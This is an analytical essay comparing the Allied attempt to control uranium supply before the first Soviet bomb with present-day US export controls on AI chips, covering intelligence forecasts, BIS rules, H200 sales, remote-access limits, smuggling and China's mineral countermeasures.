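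The government also used prisoners to build its plants. They made up most of the roughly 45,000 people who built the plutonium works in the Urals in 1947 and 1948. An article published by the Historical Association puts the investment in the whole project at billions of roubles, but the budget left out much of what the project took from people and countries. Prisoners lost their labour and health to it, and occupied countries gave up ore that they might have sold elsewhere for more. The Combined Policy Committee had assumed that poor ore would be too expensive for the Soviet Union. That assumption makes much less sense for a government that can use forced labour than for a company that has to hire its miners.

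### How much uranium the first reactors needed

Kurchatov's first reactor, F-1, achieved a chain reaction in Moscow on 25 December 1946 with about 46 tons of uranium. The first production reactor, "A", started in the Urals in June 1948 with 150 tons, so the two together needed about 196 tons.

The 300 tons of captured German material would have contained about 254 tons of uranium if it had all been the usual oxide, U3O8. That would have been enough for both reactors, with nearly a quarter left over for losses in refining. Some of the material was other compounds, so the margin was probably smaller. Oleynikov also concludes that Germany's uranium could fuel both reactors at the start.

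Shamberg's lower figure of 100 tons makes little difference. That amount would have contained about 85 tons of uranium, enough for F-1 but not for A. But by the end of 1947 the mines had supplied at least another 335 tons, not counting whatever Central Asia produced in 1946. Whichever figure is right, six months before A started the Soviet Union had obtained about twice as much uranium as the two reactors together held, or more.

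These loads were also large enough to produce a bomb. According to Shamberg, the Soviet chemical plant recovered only about 100 grams of plutonium from each ton of irradiated uranium, or 0.01 per cent. At that rate, the 6 kilograms of plutonium in a bomb like the American one of 1945 required 60 tons of uranium, more than twice what the Americans had needed. The first load of reactor A could therefore have produced enough plutonium for two bombs.

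Groves's estimate that the Trust's side had 97 per cent of current uranium output is a poor guide to whether a rival could build a bomb, because a rival needs a certain quantity of uranium, however small a part of the world total that is. If the controlling group holds a share *s* of a total supply *T*, everyone else has (1 − *s*) × *T*. To stop a rival that needs a quantity *Q*, the group must keep that amount below *Q*.

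A group that controls 97 per cent of the world's uranium can deny a rival the 196 tons it needs only if the total supply stays below about 6,500 tons. The Manhattan Project alone had acquired oxide containing about 7,700 tons of uranium by the end of 1946. If that had been 97 per cent of the world's supply, the other 3 per cent would have been about 240 tons, more than enough for F-1 and A. The larger the world's output, the higher the share the group must control. The Trust paid companies to mine more uranium in the Congo and later South Africa, which made a 97 per cent share less effective at keeping uranium from a rival, unless the Trust could be sure of every ton.

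Even this calculation overstates the Trust's effectiveness, because most Soviet uranium came from outside the remaining 3 per cent. The sources were captured stocks, which were not part of current output, and mines that produced little or nothing in 1945. Uranium can also be stockpiled, so a government that obtained only 40 tons a year would have enough to load both reactors after five years.

A rival can also switch to a reactor that needs less uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen than ordinary water, slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. A reactor that uses it instead of graphite needs 10 to 15 times less uranium. The Soviet government set up a separate laboratory in December 1945 to develop such reactors, and the first experimental one was complete in April 1949. If the Soviet Union had been unable to build graphite reactors, it would have needed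 perhaps 10 to 15 tons of uranium for a heavy-water reactor, compared with the 150 tons used in reactor A. Preventing it from getting so little uranium would have been nearly impossible, although making heavy water is difficult and would have taken time.

Uranium beyond the minimum is still useful because it allows a country to run more reactors and build more bombs. The Soviet supply in 1950 was enough to load reactor A more than twelve times. The Trust's purchases could have limited the size of a Soviet arsenal even if they could not prevent the first bomb.

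### The forecasts

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic device on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, an American intelligence report had given mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the forecasts changed.

| Forecast | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| American, October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| American, June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
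| American, December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| American, July 1948 and August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |

The American analysts' judgments became less accurate as they learned more. They thought the Soviet Union had very little rich ore and that the Trust had cut off supplies from abroad. They were largely right about the ore. Mellor writes that the Soviet Union did not discover a rich and secure source at home until 1963. But the analysts overestimated how much rich ore mattered, and they trusted pre-war geological surveys over evidence that somebody was refining uranium in bulk.

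The best such evidence came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In early 1947 a source there reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium can turn uranium oxide into metal, and the CIA obtained papers showing that three railway wagons of calcium had gone to Elektrostal. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was probably building two large plutonium reactors, but that the ore it was known to have could not support them and the programme must be going badly.

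Steury finds it incredible that they paid so little attention to the calcium. The calcium estimate was too high, since it implied 60 tons of uranium metal a month, or 720 tons a year, and the mines supplied only 275 tons in 1947. But the calcium was still better evidence of what the Soviet government was trying to do than the geological estimates, which were too low.

The same June 1947 report estimated that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide available. Whichever kind of ton was meant, that contained about 400 tons of uranium or more, roughly twice what F-1 and A held. By that estimate, the Soviet Union had enough ore for its first bomb. The mistake was to ask whether there was enough uranium for two very large reactors, when the bomb required only one smaller reactor.

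The analysts also misjudged when the first Soviet reactor started. In their June 1947 report, they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just started a small experimental reactor, and that it would then progress as fast as the United States had. The Americans had taken a little over 31 months from Fermi's first chain reaction to their first test in July 1945, so the analysts arrived at January 1950. But the Soviet reactor, F-1, had been running since December 1946, and Stalin had kept it secret. The Soviet Union tested its bomb 32 months after F-1 started. Steury argues that American experience did not provide a valid timeline for the Soviet programme, but for this stage it was accurate to within a few weeks. If the analysts had known when F-1 started, the same method would have given August 1949.

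Groves had argued that Soviet industry was too weak to come close to matching the Manhattan Project. He had some grounds for this. Reactor A broke down several times. The Nuclear Museum dates its first satisfactory operation to the autumn of 1948, and the reactor was out of service for major repairs from January to late March 1949. But the Soviet government could make up for weak industry by putting more people and factories to work on its bomb project than a peacetime American government would have.

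The Soviet Union also bought equipment abroad. Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, spent about $3 million between late 1946 and 1948 on goods that Lowenhaupt believed were for the atomic programme. They included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. An American intelligence report of March 1948 nevertheless assumed that Western export controls were working and that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment.

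Espionage helped mainly with research and design. Kurchatov had read more than 200 intelligence reports on the American project by the time he set up Laboratory No. 2 in 1943. His scientists could learn from stolen documents which methods worked, but they still needed uranium. American analysts made too much of this, believing that the shortage of rich ore cancelled out any advantage from spies or German scientists. After Hiroshima, everyone also knew that a bomb was possible, so Soviet leaders could spend heavily without fearing that the idea would fail. Even with all this help, the Soviet Union took about as long as the United States to get from a first reactor to a bomb. The help may only have offset the disadvantages of a country devastated by the war.

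Some of the intelligence work succeeded. Lowenhaupt credits the early tracking of German scientists with persuading the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one.

### Whether shortage delayed the Soviet bomb

Uranium was scarce at first. Boris Chirkov, the director of Combine No. 6, recalled Stalin telling him that the United States would need about five years to arm its air force with atomic bombs, and that Kurchatov thought a Soviet bomb was realistic in the same time "if he could have uranium". In his 1946 report, Kurchatov wrote that the German find had substantially changed the prospects for the reactor and every other uranium installation. Khariton later said that Kurchatov believed it had saved the project a year.

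If that is right, the bomb would have taken a year longer had the Soviet teams not found the uranium. They did find it, so this does not show that the shortage delayed the actual programme by a year. Mellor takes a middle position, writing that lack of uranium stalled the programme in the first few years after the war, "but not for long", because Czechoslovakia and Germany then supplied a windfall.

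The dates suggest that other problems caused much of the delay. The Soviet leadership did not make the bomb its highest priority until after Hiroshima. In the summer of 1945 the German scientists in Moscow had so little to do that their hosts took them to the Bolshoi Theatre. The captured uranium had reached the Soviet Union by the end of 1945, but the plant at Elektrostal worked out how to make pure metal only between June and November 1946. The F-1 reactor started in December. So for much of 1946 Kurchatov had oxide but was waiting for somebody to refine it, as the Americans had waited for the refinery at Port Hope in 1942.

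A shortage of ore is even less likely to explain delays to the Soviet bomb after 1946. Once there was enough uranium to load reactor A, the programme still had to finish building the reactor, repair it and learn to separate plutonium from intensely radioactive metal. The separation plant delivered its first product in February 1949, and workers did not finish the plutonium parts for the bomb until that August.

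The mining figures allow a rough test of Kurchatov's estimate. Without the German stocks, F-1 would have needed most of the 60 tons that the foreign mines supplied in 1946, plus whatever Central Asia produced that year, and would probably have started some months into 1947. At the average rate for 1947, the mines would have supplied enough for both reactors around the middle of that year, or somewhat later if most of the output came towards the end. If turning the ore into metal took about six months, reactor A could have started in the first half of 1948 or soon after, close to its actual date.

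By this calculation, losing the German uranium might have set the Soviet Union back by less than a year. The calculation leaves out the effects of a delay to the F-1 reactor, which Kurchatov's team used to settle the operating conditions and materials for the production reactor. It also assumes that the mines would have grown at the same speed. A year is therefore a reasonable upper estimate, and it comes from Kurchatov, who was best placed to judge. But if he formed this view in 1946, he could not have known how quickly the mines in Saxony would expand.

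This also suggests that the Americans could have delayed the Soviet bomb by several months, and perhaps by a year, if they had reached Oranienburg and Neustadt before the Soviet teams. Removing the Belgian ore from Stassfurt probably achieved less, because the Soviet Union found enough uranium for its first two reactors anyway. The Belgian ore might have let it start another reactor sooner.

The Trust's purchases in the Congo probably had little effect on the date of the first Soviet test. Even if Belgium had agreed to the Soviet request for uranium in 1949, the ore would have arrived too late for the test that August. Mellor argues that the purchases had a longer-term effect, and that the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons only in the 1970s, after it began mining the Siberian deposit discovered in 1963.

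Soviet supply figures make it doubtful that ore was the main limit for so long. In 1950 the Soviet Union obtained 1,881 tons of uranium, equal to about 2,400 short tons of oxide. That was roughly three-quarters of what the Combined Development Agency received in 1952. The United States also had its own mines, but the Soviet Union was no longer desperately short. Its supply was less secure, however, because most of it came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where unrest in the 1950s made Soviet leaders worry about relying on those mines.

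## How states now control AI chips

An AI chip passes through companies in several countries before it reaches a data centre. The United States tries to control where it goes mainly through export controls, laws that forbid companies to send listed goods abroad without a licence. It has changed these rules repeatedly since 2022, and the Chinese government has sometimes blocked imports of chips that the Americans were willing to sell.

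### From design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that companies use for large AI models. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Nvidia has no chip factory, so TSMC in Taiwan makes its chips. TSMC had about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and a larger share of the most advanced work.

TSMC builds the circuits in layers on discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or add new material. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship one to China.

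The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory, and SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. After a packaging plant joins the memory to the processor, other firms build the finished chips into servers. Many of the servers go to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest companies that rent out computing power.

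American law applies directly to Nvidia. To reach factories abroad, the Commerce Department uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some. Washington can therefore require a licence for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to a buyer in Asia. It has no such direct control over ASML's most important machines, and has relied on persuading the Dutch government.

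### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and tools for making such chips in China. A chip needed a licence if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on its chips and selling the new versions in China as the A800 and H800.

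A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. The main measure became "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

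The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, roughly the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

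Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP is about 2,400, and because the chip is so large, its density is about half the limit. But it has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, and the thresholds did not cover memory speed.

### Chipmaking equipment and the foundries

Controls on Nvidia's chips would matter much less if China could make its own advanced chips. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security therefore tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the bureau said it aimed to "further impair" Chinese production of advanced chips. The legal text, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also extended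 the reach of American law over equipment made abroad.

The controls had another weakness at the foundries, the factories that make chips under contract. In 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and found silicon from TSMC, a foundry Huawei had been barred from using since 2020. A foundry sees the design and the customer's name, but it may not know that the customer is buying for somebody else.

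In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging plants. They must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance by pointing to government approval of its designer. In April 2026 the Bureau (2026) postponed an approaching deadline in this rule.

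### The framework of 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, announced on 13 January 2025, would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. It would have largely exempted eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. It would also have barred exports to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and limited how many chips most other countries could receive.

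Controlling chips does little good if a rival can copy the finished model, so the framework also covered model weights, the numbers inside a trained AI model that determine its answers. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, though it kept the earlier controls on China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the bureau also warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law. The bureau reasoned that the chips were probably made with American technology and without a licence.

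### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began to require one. The company took a charge of $5.5 billion linked to the change, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July the government reversed its position and promised licences, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

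In December 2025 Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes a shift in Washington's thinking from outright denial to managed access. Officials hoped Chinese companies would keep buying American chips, slowing the growth of Chinese chipmakers, while the newest American designs remained unavailable to China.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | American terms for sale to China |
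|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | No licence needed until April 2025; licences promised from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Not allowed |

The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100 but has more and faster memory. American policy had kept chips this fast from China for two years, and the offer raised the permitted TPP to more than six times the H20's.

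The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such applications, but now they would consider each one on its merits. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce supply to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

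The chips also had to travel from Taiwan to China by way of the United States, where they were subject to a 25 per cent import duty. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour. The detour reportedly made the Chinese government worry that somebody might tamper with the chips.

Sales started slowly. In late February Nvidia had a licence to export a small number of H200s but had earned no revenue from them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that none of the chips had been delivered and that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July a US official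 told Congress that H200 exports to China had been minimal.

That was out of date by the autumn. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

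The number of H200s that reached Chinese data centres is unclear. Financial Express, citing Reuters, puts about 600,000 in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If the quarter's sales had included all 600,000, the price would have been $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong did not yet count as sales, or they came through other sellers, or the figure is too high. The American limits would allow 600,000, since ten buyers could order 750,000 between them.

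If the figure is roughly right, the Chinese government was keeping out far more H200s than it let in. It wanted technology companies to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. This weakens the case for managed access, because a government determined to build up its own industry can limit imports whatever Washington decides. It also makes the effect of American controls hard to measure, because either government may be the reason a Chinese company lacks chips.

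Trump still seems to favour selling older chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 he suggested Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such a policy would preserve an American lead without permanently denying China powerful chips.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by renting computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia and sending its data over the internet. The bureau had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

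The United States changed course with a rule released in mid-November 2026 that took effect on the 19th. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

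The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. With 750 chips of the same speed, it would have needed about five months. The limit would slow such a project but not prevent it, although the largest models now take far more computing power than V3 did.

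Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the bureau tried to prevent evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. The rule also applies if the owner starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, or builds the chips into foreign equipment. Operators already above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

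The rule also tightened controls on physical shipments by requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that somebody will pass them on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States can report the shipments instead. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule formally abolished the 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

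The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. In its press release, the bureau unusually attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government. A court might uphold the limits on exports but reject control over a foreign company's rental business.

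### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a country that is allowed to receive them, then send them on to China. Outsiders know little about how many chips they move. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

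Prosecutors have caught only part of the smuggling. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips.

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. American officials are investigating whether it diverted them to China, which Megaspeed denies.

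Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 he answered questions from House committee leaders behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours, and accounts of what he conceded differ. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026), citing several lawmakers, reports that he admitted Nvidia's own chips were smuggled. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the foreign affairs committee, recalls that Huang made a narrower admission about American chips and did not specify Nvidia's. A committee press release says Huang refused to answer whether he stood by his earlier denials.

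The narrower version is safer until the committees publish the transcript. Either way, Huang's testimony, like his earlier denials, is weak evidence of how much smuggling takes place, because he had a commercial reason to play it down and may not have known. Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US-China technology competition, told CBS News that a customer could have diverted chips despite Nvidia's best efforts to track them (*After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*).

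Two days later Huang told a Senate committee that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling and had appointed a chief compliance officer. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, also quotes him as saying he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

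Renting computing power overseas probably matters more to China than smuggling chips. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has argued for tighter controls, forecast that overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on enforcement. On the institute's forecast, even perfect enforcement of the controls on both renting and smuggling would leave China with about three-fifths of the advanced computing power it would otherwise have had.

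### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Much of the rest has to come from chips that China makes itself or imports legally. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's output may have grown since, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. But if he was right, the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in late 2026 outnumbered Huawei's 2025 production by three to one, and each was faster than a Huawei chip.

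Chinese factories have had to make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. They can print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many finished processors they can produce.

The controls hinder Chinese chipmakers but also bring them customers. The day after the rental rule appeared, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest foundry, rose by as much as 9 per cent, while shares in the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent. Investors evidently expected the rule to help companies that make chips and hurt those that use them. Nvidia has argued against the controls for years on similar grounds, saying that they help Chinese chipmakers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in October 2025 that Nvidia's share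 of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

It is less clear how much the controls have held back Chinese AI models. Epoch AI, a research organization, calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies started earlier and spent more. Chinese developers also trained many of their models on American chips that they had bought legally, including DeepSeek's H800s, or rented abroad. Their record so far is therefore weak evidence of how they would do with Chinese chips alone.

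### China's counter-controls

China holds chokepoints of its own in the materials used in chips, magnets and weapons. It produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

In December 2024, soon after the American rules on chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during the dispute over Trump's tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes how these controls grew and how China later suspended some of them.

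On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they owned at least half. Until then, Huawei and others could restructure or trade through affiliates that were not on the list. The change could affect tens of thousands of companies, according to *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). In October China broadened its rare-earth controls.

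Both governments eased their controls after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended the mineral ban and its newest controls on rare earths, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the subsidiary rule until 9 November 2026. The American government had given up a restriction on technology to keep its supply of minerals, which is strong evidence that the Chinese controls worked. But China kept its general licensing system and its ban on exports to American military users.

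The rental rule of November 2026 strained this truce. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports, and argued that the rule broke an understanding between Trump and Xi. The two leaders met in Shenzhen that week without a breakthrough. On 24 November China still extended the suspension of the mineral ban, but only until 27 January 2027. The extension avoided an immediate dispute and let Beijing threaten another within two months.

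### Intel and Nexperia

Governments have also intervened in the ownership and management of chip companies. On 22 August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, for 9.9 per cent of Intel, an American company that designs processors and runs its own factories. Of this money, $5.7 billion came from grants Intel had already won under a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion came from an existing programme to make secure chips for the military.

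The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its factory business fell below 51 per cent. This condition is the clearest sign that the government wanted an American company that could make advanced chips if supplies from Taiwan failed. Unlike Howe's purchase of Eldorado shares in 1942, the deal was public from the start, and it gave the state much less control.

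The Dutch government went further with Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and other products. Nexperia belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the American blacklist, so the subsidiary rule of September 2025 put it at risk of losing access to American technology. On 30 September, the day after that rule appeared, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods that allowed him to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. In early October, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put a trustee in charge of nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia.

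Karremans left Nexperia under Wingtech's ownership. But he had overlooked or underestimated how much the company relied on China to finish its products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe and sent about 70 per cent of them to China for packaging. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Within weeks carmakers were running short of parts that cost a few cents each, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico.

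China began allowing exports for civilian use after the Trump-Xi meeting, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025. The dispute within the company continued because the court's measures stayed in force and the Dutch and Chinese parts of Nexperia had stopped cooperating. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into the company's management and kept Zhang suspended.

Intel has sold few AI chips, and Nexperia makes none. No government has taken a comparable stake in Nvidia, TSMC or ASML to control AI, although Taiwan's government helped found TSMC in 1987 and still owns about 6 per cent of it.

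## Where uranium and computing power are alike and where they differ

The Allies tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union mostly by buying it, and the United States tries to keep AI chips from China mostly by restricting their sale. Either method works only if the rival cannot manage without what is withheld. Advanced chips come from fewer producers than uranium did, and a new producer needs much longer to catch up. But AI developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing power, and a finished AI model is easy to copy.

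### The analogy of 2024

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares uranium with computing power in an appendix. The paper mainly argues that governments can regulate compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, more easily than data or algorithms, because officials can spot a large cluster of chips and measure its compute, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and a few companies dominate several steps of production.

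Miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which an enrichment plant turns into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material. In the analogy, a factory turns raw materials into chips, and a data centre uses the chips to train a model that may pass some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor both.

Sastry and colleagues add in a footnote that the comparison is inexact because enrichment changes the uranium itself, whereas training processes data and does not change the chips. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

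They were also thinking of a later period than the 1940s. The controls they find encouraging include International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, serial numbers and limits on exports of nuclear equipment. They partly credit these with the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism. The Combined Development Trust had no inspectors and tried to control ore, so its failure to prevent the Soviet bomb is evidence against the idea that controlling a raw material is enough, but not against the later system.

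The analogy between uranium and AI chips has several limits. Border officials can detect uranium by its radiation, but chips emit none. Enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has many. The nuclear controls also took decades and several crises to develop.

The most serious limit of the comparison is that someone with moderate expertise who obtains a model's published weights can skip the training and the chips it requires. By contrast, knowing how to design a bomb has rarely been enough to build one. Soviet scientists had stolen American documents but still had to find uranium.

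| Property | Uranium, 1942–1949 | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | Two companies and the German state in 1942 | One main designer, one main manufacturer, one maker of the finest lithography machines |
| Substitutes | Poorer ore; reactors that need less uranium | Slower chips in larger numbers; better training methods; copied models |
| Quantity a rival needs | About 196 metric tons for the first two Soviet reactors | No fixed amount; leading models need more each year |
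| Wear and replacement | Ore keeps indefinitely | Chips fail or become outdated within years |
| Detection | Few outward signs in a closed country | Large data centres are visible; single chips are easy to hide |
| Civilian uses | Minor | Very many |
| Supplier's interest | Willing to sell to the Allies at a good price | Wants to sell to the rival as well |
| Secrecy | Buyers hid the purpose until August 1945 | The purpose and the rules are public |

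### How long the supply will stay concentrated

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market and that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. For comparison, Sastry and colleagues report that each of the goods restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

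Critics reply that this concentration won't last. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a June 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that AI has no excludable input, meaning one its owners can reliably keep from others. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few states can get. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

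The commentary overstates how easily states could be denied uranium. It describes nuclear technology as dependent on finite raw materials found in a few places, which is close to what American officials believed in 1945. Prospectors then found large deposits in Ontario and Saxony, and South African gold mines turned out to contain uranium too. Plutonium and enriched uranium stayed scarce because few states could build the plants to make them, and advanced chips are scarce for much the same reason.

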